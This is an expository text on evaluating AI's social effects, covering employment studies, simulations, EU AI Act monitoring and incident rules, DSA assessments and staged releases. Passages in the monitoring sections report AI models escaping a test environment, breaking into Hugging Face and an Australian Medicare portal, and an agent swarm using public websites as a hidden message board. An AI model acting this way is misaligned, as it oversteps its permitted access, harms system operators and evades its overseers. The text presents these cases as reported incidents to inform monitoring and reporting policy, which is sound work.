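The table simplifies a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who acknowledge that "human-centred" has many meanings and that some definitions already include communities and society. The EU's seven requirements also include society, since one of them is societal and environmental well-being. Society-centred AI is therefore better understood as a correction to what developers measure than as an alternative to the European approach.

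A user test at a university might show that ChatGPT improves essays. Wang and colleagues would also ask questions that the test can't answer, such as which students know how to use ChatGPT well, which ones teachers catch and accuse of cheating, and how teachers change their courses in response. Even a student who never uses ChatGPT may be affected if the university replaces essays with oral exams.

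Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They illustrate it with three disruptive events, in law, education and work, which popular media discussed widely between March and May 2023. Because journalists report sudden and surprising events, cases chosen this way tend to leave out slow changes. They also can't show how common any effect is.

Some of what society-centred AI requires may be impossible to measure. Researchers can randomise towns, but they can't observe how the European Union's courts or politics would have developed without AI, because there is only one European Union. Pedreschi and colleagues also want recommenders to serve "collective utility", but they give no way to calculate it. A faster journey for commuters may mean a noisier street for residents, and measuring both doesn't determine how much noise a saved minute is worth. Wang and colleagues refuse to combine benefits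 and harms into a single result, because a total could conceal that one group gains while another loses. An assessor can report who gains and who loses, as they propose, but somebody still has to decide whether the distribution is acceptable.

The political proposals need separate arguments. Pedreschi and colleagues want to spread ownership of recommenders across many smaller companies. This might make data easier to obtain, but their evidence on feedback loops doesn't establish that small companies would build less harmful recommenders. The society-centred label also needs a test that a company could fail. Before release, the company could name a group outcome, such as the number of eligible people who apply for a benefit, and state what result would count as failure.

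### What employment figures can settle

When researchers can't randomise, they compare groups that formed for other reasons. Research on young people's jobs shows how much the results depend on which groups are compared. Most of these studies combine employment records with ratings of each occupation's *exposure*, meaning how far AI could do or assist with its tasks.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in the data throughout. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it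 had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that report intensive AI use don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

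Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November 2026, when it found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). A Swedish study, which used official registers of the entire workforce up to June 2025 (AlphaGalileo, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*), reached a conclusion in between.

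| Country | Whom the researchers compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Number employed | 19% gap |
| France | Young people in more and less exposed occupations; firms with and without intensive AI use | Permanent hires; total employment | Larger fall in hires; no significant difference in total employment |
| Canada | Young people in jobs with more and less exposure | Hiring | No broad evidence that AI has cut hiring substantially |
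| Sweden | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations at the same employer | Number employed | 6.5% relative fall |

The French and American results conflict less than they seem. For example, a firm with 100 employees might go from hiring 20 people a year and losing 20 to hiring 14 and losing 14. Its hiring would have fallen by 30% with no change in headcount, but six fewer young people a year would get their first job there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the American gap came from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving or being dismissed. And the French figure for total employment covers workers of all ages, so employment among the youngest could easily have fallen without showing up in it.

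The Canadian finding is harder to reconcile with the American one. In the US payroll data, less exposed occupations took on more young people, which suggests that something specific to exposed work had changed. If young people are struggling across occupations, a general cause is more likely. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists possible causes, including the pandemic, population growth through immigration, and trade tensions with the United States. But a weak economy could also hide an effect of AI, and the two countries may have adopted AI at different speeds.

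Even within the American data, the size of the gap depends on what the researchers control for. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms they could follow from 2018.

| Held constant | Relative fall for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
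| All three | 8.0 |

With all three held constant, the plausible range runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. Most of the difference comes from adjusting for education, and the data can't show whether that adjustment is right. It removes part of AI's real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, but it removes something AI didn't cause if graduates are doing worse because the pandemic disrupted their studies.

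Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that in France, jobs that people can do remotely also tend to be easier to automate. The article mentions a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives a headline figure of 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. Without a comparison, readers can't tell how much of such a drop is due to AI, remote work or the economy.

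American employment in the occupations most exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, so a later fall could have been a return to normal. But employment had returned roughly to its earlier relative level by November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and then kept falling for more than three years. This timing offers some evidence that AI contributed, since a simple correction would have stopped at the earlier level. However, other lasting changes, such as remote work, could also have caused the continued fall.

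ADP's clients also differ from the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large census survey, where the estimate's range included zero. The two gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at about 23 and 21 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry that some jobs may have moved to firms outside their sample, such as new, small businesses.

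Spillovers are a problem here too. Imagine 1,000 young people in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others. If AI leads 100 to take jobs in the second group instead of the first, employment falls by 10% in the first and rises by 10% in the second. The same calculation as before gives a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. The American figures look a little like this, since total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%. But employment in every older age group grew, by up to 11%, so young workers probably fell behind older ones overall as well. The researchers found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but that measure doesn't count graduates whose first job is in a less exposed occupation.

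Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't may not isolate AI's effect on hiring. AI World summarises a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. Junior hiring slowed sharply at adopting firms from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. But firms that choose to adopt AI may already have been planning to hire fewer juniors. They may also take customers from competitors, which then hire fewer people without using any AI.

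Employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% overall, so the payroll data contradict claims that AI had already caused mass unemployment by June 2026. These studies also give policymakers reason to look at first jobs as well as layoffs. They can't establish how much of the gap AI caused, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) likewise calls the net effect uncertain, because the data cover a short period and firms still make only modest use of AI.

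Waiting will provide more data but not a better comparison group. A government that planned to subsidise AI for small firms could create one by starting in randomly chosen regions and tracking young people's employment in all regions, including at firms that took no subsidy.

### Simulating a society

A simulation lets researchers try conditions that don't exist yet, such as a town where everyone uses the same app. In a rule-based simulation, researchers create artificial people, called agents, and give each one simple rules. The agents act, the simulation updates their surroundings, and the cycle repeats.

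Traffic is a convenient example because mistakes are easy to see. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and caused such queues that residents couldn't leave their driveways. A minimal simulation of such a case takes four steps:

1. Create 1,000 drivers on a motorway where an accident has raised the journey time to 30 minutes.
2. Add a side street that takes 10 minutes when empty and 10 + *n*/20 minutes when *n* drivers use it.
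3. Give some of the drivers an app that sends them all down the side street.
4. Record everyone's journey time, then repeat with a different share of app users.

With 100 app users, the side street takes 15 minutes and each of them saves 15. With 400, it takes 30 minutes and nobody saves any time. With 800, it takes 50 minutes, so the app adds 20 minutes to each user's trip. A test with a few drivers would have missed this. A realistic model would include a map, different destinations and an app that detects the queue. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a study of this kind, in which navigation services could increase travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once enough drivers used them.

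To check a simulation, researchers adjust its numbers to fit some real observations and then see whether it predicts others they had set aside. But quite different rules can fit the same observations. Suppose the city has timed the side street only when it was empty and when 100 drivers used it. The formula 10 + *n*²/2,000 fits both measurements just as well as the original formula.

| Drivers on the side street | 10 + *n*/20 | 10 + *n*²/2,000 |
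|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 (measured) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 200 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 400 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

Both versions fit everything the city knows, but their answers to the city's question differ by an hour. More timings with 100 drivers wouldn't show which version is right.

Human behaviour is hard to reduce to a formula, so some researchers use language models to simulate people. They give the model a description of each simulated person, or agent, possibly with a memory of earlier events. They then give it what that person would see, such as a survey question or a neighbour's message, and the model generates a response. In a simulated society, each agent's response becomes part of the other agents' input in the next round.

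In the best-known validation study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered questions from a large social survey in the role of each person. It matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. For someone who repeated 80% of her answers, for example, the model would have matched about 68%.

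Tests published in 2025 were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al.) compared people with their simulated "twins" in 19 studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than a model given basic facts such as age and sex. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because most people give similar answers. If three quarters of a group say yes to a question, an agent that predicts yes for everyone is right 75% of the time without capturing any differences between people.

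In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations in which language-model agents interact. They found that researchers often judged a simulation by whether its behaviour seemed believable, which is a weak test of models trained to write believable text. The 2026 studies of simulated chatbot users support this concern, because the simulated users were a poor guide to what real people did.

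Surveys also test agents one at a time, so good survey results can't establish that a simulated crowd will behave like a real one. A small bias towards agreement might hardly affect questionnaire answers, but could produce a consensus that real people would never reach once agents respond to one another for fifty rounds. Vaid's networks avoid this difficulty because their AI agents are the population under study, rather than stand-ins for people.

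A language model may also reproduce a famous experiment because its training data included the results. Researchers can guard against this by using results that were still unpublished when its training ended. Even then, they are testing the model only on how people behave under today's conditions. A model that correctly predicts how employers respond to application letters now may have been trained on data from a time when a good letter took effort. That data provides little basis for predicting what employers will do when every letter is good, and they may start to rely on personal contacts or tests instead.

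Simulations are still useful for deciding what to measure next. The city with two formulas can test them before 400 drivers fill the side street. It can ask the app's provider to send 200 drivers that way one morning and time the journey. If it takes 20 minutes, the original formula is the better guide, and if it takes 30, the city should limit the diversion before more people install the app.

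## Finding and acting on effects after release

Suppose a provider tests a new chatbot on 3,000 people and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. The harm may still be fairly common. If it affects a share *p* of users, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test on 3,000 people can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, that rate would harm 100,000 people.

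The limit is higher if testers overlook cases. If they recognise only one case in five, the same clean result is compatible with a rate of 1 in 200, or 500,000 people. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the provider would need 300,000 testers, even if they never missed a case. No provider will recruit that many, so somebody has to keep looking after release, which is called post-market monitoring.

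### What the AI Act requires

Article 72, which SpringLex reproduces, requires providers of high-risk systems to write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use. Where relevant, they must also examine how a system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a company that sold heat maps like Chicago's might never learn whom officers stopped because of them.

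Article 9 requires providers to use what they learn to look for risks that their earlier risk assessment missed. For example, if several towns report that provisional payments have left housing benefit applicants in debt, the software's provider has to consider whether better design or instructions would help. But monitoring under Article 72 mainly checks that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, so a provider could monitor accuracy for years without counting how many people still apply for the benefit.

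Article 73 adds a duty to report *serious incidents* to the authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
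|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

A provider that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first. The provider must investigate and correct the problem, and the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

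Sources disagree about when the duties in Articles 72 and 73 start. The law that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 names only parts of Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert says both articles have applied to AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date. Hennis says the high-risk duties do not apply yet. His reading is more convincing, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the duties do not yet cover any system.

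According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that buys its software in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the provider has to monitor it.

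The guidance is also late. The European Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the amended law, it is instead to issue guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

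Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already separately report serious incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) says that OpenAI did so after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a machine learning company. It warns that future incidents may not be reportable. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

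### Harm that never counts as an incident

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it interferes significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. The Commission sensibly wants to spare authorities many reports that need no action, but an authority that receives only large cases can't notice that many small ones have the same cause.

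The draft also requires a causal link, meaning that the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the system. Slow effects on health will usually fail this test. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people become seriously depressed in a year anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 11 among its users. Without further evidence, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of those 11 cases is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A provider could honestly decide that no single case is reportable, even if the chatbot had 100 million users and so caused 100,000 cases of serious depression in a year.

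Other effects produce no individual case. Nobody can say when caseworkers lost the ability to judge a difficult file, and a family that never applied for a benefit has no refusal to report. There is also no single event to point to when pupils gradually stop confiding in adults or writers' stories become more alike.

Even sudden and strange events can fall below the legal threshold for a serious incident. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. Hennis argues that this was probably not a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. But it would have been a useful warning that agents were acting outside their task. A provider needs its own log of such events, with a lower threshold than the law's.

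### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A company's analysis of conversations | What people ask, how the AI responds, and how both change | What people do afterwards; people who don't use the product |
| Incident databases | Kinds of failure that have already happened somewhere | Harm that nobody publicised; how common a failure is |
| Surveys | Changes in people's lives, including those of non-users | Changes that people don't notice; people who don't answer |
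| Complaints | Specific harm, described by the person who suffered it | People who don't know that an AI was involved or have given up |
| Researchers' access to company data | Questions that the company did not ask | Anything the company didn't record or doesn't have to share |

Companies that run chatbots have by far the most data, but reading private conversations would be intrusive. Anthropic's solution, Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, has a language model do the reading:

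1. The model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The model gives each group a title and a description.
4. The system discards groups that are too small, so that nobody can recognise an individual.
5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, arranged from general topics to specific ones.

Clio can find uses that nobody listed before release, which a search for known problems can't do. But discarding small groups to protect privacy also removes rare uses, and some of those may cause serious harm.

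Analysts can count a known problem by having a model check every conversation for it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this with about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for acting against one's own values in about one in 6,000. Users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than others, so a company that relied on ratings would have had an incentive to produce more of them.

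The researchers mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to her sister may send it, rewrite it or delete it. Small error rates also matter a great deal when cases are this rare. A rate of one in 1,300 across 1.5 million conversations gives about 1,150 cases. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would add about 1,500 false cases, more than the true ones.

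OpenAI has published similar figures. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, which is about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week. The sample left out users who said they were under 18, so it can't be used to answer questions about children. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million of 800 million people. OpenAI can use this estimate to see how many people need a good response, but not to determine whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse, because there is no comparison group.

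Incident databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely heavily on news reports, so they mainly record what journalists have noticed. Before buying a product, a deployer can search these databases for failures of similar ones. But a rise in entries may only mean that journalists are covering AI more.

Complaints are easy to misread as well. The benefits office's software originally flagged 900 eligible people by mistake. If one in 20 complained, the office would receive 45 complaints. If people then learned that complaining was useless and only one in 50 complained, the same number of mistakes would produce 18 complaints, and a manager might conclude that the software had improved. Phoning a random 100 flagged applicants each year would give a better estimate of how many people are flagged by mistake.

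### A precedent for yearly assessments

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their *systemic risks* every year, even if no incident has occurred. They must also reduce these risks and undergo an independent audit. The risks include negative effects on minors, elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being, so the DSA covers much of the slow and diffuse harm that Article 73 leaves out.

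The first reports, which companies published in late 2024, were disappointing as evidence. In a March 2025 review, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of campaigning organisations, criticised companies for providing too little data to show how large the risks were or whether their countermeasures worked. It also found that companies focused more on harmful posts by users than on the design of their own services. The group favours strict enforcement and saw only the public versions, from which companies may remove confidential information. Still, outsiders can't check a company's claim that it has reduced a risk unless it publishes measurements from before and after.

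The same rules now apply to an AI chatbot. According to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had designated an AI chatbot. Stanciuc gives the end of November as the compliance deadline, but the Commission's own announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027, so there is no assessment to judge yet.

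It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation relies on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people also use ChatGPT to chat, often without any web search. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled this. The answer matters a lot for social effects, because an assessment of search alone would not cover the conversations of someone who confides in ChatGPT every night.

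The designation also lets researchers vetted by the authorities request internal data to study systemic risks, while others can use publicly accessible data. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. With ChatGPT data, researchers could compare users before and after an update. They would still have to survey people to learn whether those who talked to ChatGPT more saw their friends less.

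### Releasing a system in stages

Monitoring is far more informative if some people don't have the new system yet. In a *staged release*, the provider gives the system to a small random group, compares them with a random group that keeps the old version, and then decides whether to release it more widely. This also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because the provider gets evidence from real use while it can still change course easily.

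Detecting a small effect requires large groups. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 users of a companion app talk to it for more than four hours a day, and the provider worries that a warmer version will raise this to 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the provider needs about 163,000 people in each group. That is impossible in a laboratory, but if the app has 100 million users, each group is only 0.16% of them.

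The provider should write its decision rule before the release, when nobody has a result to defend yet. For example, it could put 200,000 people in each group for four weeks and widen the release only if the plausible range for the increase is entirely below 1 in 1,000. It would withdraw the new version if the range is entirely above zero.

| Measured increase per 1,000 users | Plausible range | Decision |
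|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Widen the release |
| 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.1 | Keep the groups as they are and measure for longer |
| 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.5 | Return everyone to the old version |

Under this rule, a version that really raised heavy use by 1 in 1,000 would pass only about one time in 40. A provider that only looked for a significant increase would also widen the release in the middle row, because it would treat weak evidence as reassuring. The stricter rule will sometimes delay a harmless version. The provider also needs stricter limits if it checks the results more than once.

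Comparing randomly chosen users can miss spillovers, so the provider should also release the new version in some towns or regions before others. It could keep a small group on the old version for a year to catch slow effects.

### Who can order a change

A threshold is useless if the person watching the figures can't act on them. Several bodies can stop or change a high-risk system once the rules apply.

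| Who | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Stop using the system, which it must do if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk | It can't repair the software and may no longer have staff for the old procedure |
| Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system | It loses money by doing so |
| National market surveillance authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | It depends on reports and on having enough experts |
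| AI Office | Do the same for most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large platforms | It must first notify the national authority before a ban or recall |

The AI Office can also inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The order to keep data may be the most useful of these powers, because if a company deletes its logs after a month, no one can use them to study an effect that takes a year to appear.

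A deployer needs to settle who may switch the system off at short notice. The benefits office could authorise its head of casework to suspend the software if a monthly sample shows that it wrongly flags more than 8% of eligible people with foreign documents (the last test found 6%). If she has to wait for a quarterly committee meeting, hundreds more people may be wrongly flagged in the meantime.

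### The Medicare portal and the price of late notice

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had been researching the country's healthcare costs, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The model found that the server would run commands that anyone could send through the portal's public interface without logging in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline compiled from press reports and OpenAI's account.

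| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
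| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

The direct harm seems to have been small. The model reached public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), but neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

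The delay itself caused harm. For 84 days, Services Australia had no warning that outsiders could run instructions on its server, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Investigators then had to reconstruct events from June, which may be why they could not immediately say whether the model had written files. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*), and their operators went without warning for just as long. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

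OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the breach and another 26 to report it. A 15-day reporting limit, counted from the discovery, would have brought the email forward by only about 11 days. Better monitoring could have saved far more time. The agency also took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details after the email arrived, so an organisation that receives warnings needs an address that somebody checks and a person who knows how to handle them.

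The case also shows that monitoring that begins only after release can start too late. A review of training and evaluation activity found the breach, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the system as a research model. A model that can reach the internet can affect outsiders before it has any customers, so its developer has to start monitoring as soon as the model has that access.

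### Is the public the test population?

Critics can object that looking for effects after release turns the public into test subjects. People in a drug trial consent to take part, and an ethics committee can stop the trial. Someone who gets a new chatbot version has usually agreed only to the terms of service, and an applicant for housing benefit can't choose an office that doesn't use the software. A company that knows it can fix problems later may also be tempted to test less before release, which would contradict a safety-first policy.

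Some effects don't exist until many people use a system. A laboratory study could not have shown what happens to job applicants when everyone's letter is equally good, and a trial of 3,000 people can't reliably detect a harm that affects one in 10,000. If providers release their systems anyway, then without monitoring, people would face the same risk and nobody would learn from it.

That reply justifies monitoring for rare and collective effects, but not for problems that a modest test would have found. The British trial of medical chatbots needed only 1,298 volunteers to show that users did badly with models that had done well when tested alone. A provider that discovers such a problem among its customers has saved the cost of a trial by testing on the public.

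The people who bear the risk should get something in return, even when the effects appear only at scale. A provider can tell users that they have a new version, let them go back to the old one, and publish the results. The benefits office can't offer its applicants a choice of software, but it can keep paying them during checks, tell them what the monthly sample found, and give a claimants' organisation the right to demand a review when the error rate passes the limit.

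## Judging whether an assessment supports its claims

Regulators, auditors and journalists can rarely repeat an assessment, but they can check whether the evidence supports each claim. Checking the claims one at a time is best, because an assessor may run a careful trial of one effect and then, in the same summary, reassure readers about three others that nobody measured.

### Seven questions to ask

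| Question | A good answer | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which level did the assessors test? | The level that the claim is about: model, person with AI, organisation or society | A model's exam score as proof that its users do better |
| What did they compare? | Similar people with and without the AI | Figures from after the launch only |
| Who took part? | People like those who will use the system or live with its results | Paid volunteers who imagine being claimants |
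| How long did the test run? | At least as long as the effect takes to appear | A one-week trial behind a claim about habits |
| Which effects did they look for and not find? | The full list, with the smallest effect that each test could detect | Only the effects they found |
| What result would have stopped the release? | A threshold that they wrote down before seeing the results | No threshold, or one chosen afterwards |
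| Who paid? | The funder, and anyone who controlled access or publication | A mention of "independent experts" |

The level is the first thing to check, because answers to the other questions cannot make up for a mismatch there. In the British trial of medical chatbots, for example, testing the models on more exam questions would not have shown how badly their users did.

Assessors can easily leave out the effects they looked for and didn't find, which can make a useless product look good. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on its users, and its developer tests for 20 separate benefits. At the usual level of significance, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit that doesn't exist, so the developer has a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.975²⁰). If it publishes only that one, the result will look like solid evidence to readers who don't know about the other 19 tests.

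The question about money should also cover access and the right to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic made no redactions, that they themselves changed none of their conclusions, and that they worked only from the company's internal report. This is a good disclosure because it lets readers judge how much the review adds. It can't reassure them about other reviews under similar terms, because the public never sees a review that a company vetoes.

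Public funding doesn't solve the access problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise its work but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it has never softened a finding.

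### How published evaluations measure up

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) distinguished three layers of testing: a model's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems such as society. They found that existing tests concentrated on capabilities, which concern the model by itself. For misinformation, a capability test can show whether a model tends to produce false statements. Researchers need studies with human participants to find out whether people believe those statements, and wider studies to learn how they affect public debate.

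Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven subjects, from bias to the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report that didn't cover a subject got 0, and a vague statement such as "we check for X" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2, and a report detailed enough for readers to understand the evaluation got 3.

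Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Averages for a few developers show how uneven their reporting was.

| Developer | Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
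| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Developers and outside evaluators differ less in diligence than the gap between 0.77 and 2.64 suggests. The researchers found outside sources largely by searching for evaluations of each subject, so an outsider who had tested nothing would rarely appear in the sample, whereas a developer who had tested nothing scored zero. The comparison still helps readers find detailed evidence, which is usually not in a developer's release report.

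Outsiders can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy the training used or what it paid its moderators. Just 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour at all. Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released three years later, so developers had been able to report this information before they mostly stopped. In one of ten interviews with people at developers, a participant said that companies report nothing because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

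The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the evaluation, so a developer could earn a 3 by describing a worthless test thoroughly. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality, because they wanted to compare models independently of any application. A regulator therefore can't learn from the survey how many developers have studied loneliness, lost skills or jobs. Many developers had published very little even on the seven subjects they can assess without any users.

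### What an ImpactBench score measures

Even a detailed report of a well-run test can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. In the librarian's story about the AI tutor, Sara handed in perfect homework without learning fractions. Her marks recorded the homework correctly but had poor construct validity as a measure of what she knew.

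ImpactBench, the benchmark that the deputy head could use to question her supplier, raises the same issue on a larger scale. Its purpose is to help people judge whether AI supports or harms human well-being. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains how a score comes about:

1. Researchers define each metric as one observable behaviour and class it as good or bad. There are 460 good behaviours and 349 bad ones.
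2. A language model writes three situations for each metric and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult.
3. Another model plays the user, who has an ordinary goal and a hidden one that puts pressure on the model under test.
4. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The model under test passes if it showed a good behaviour or avoided a bad one.

In one conversation, a model first asked a student for ideas but ended up supplying a complete essay. Testing only its first answer would have missed this.

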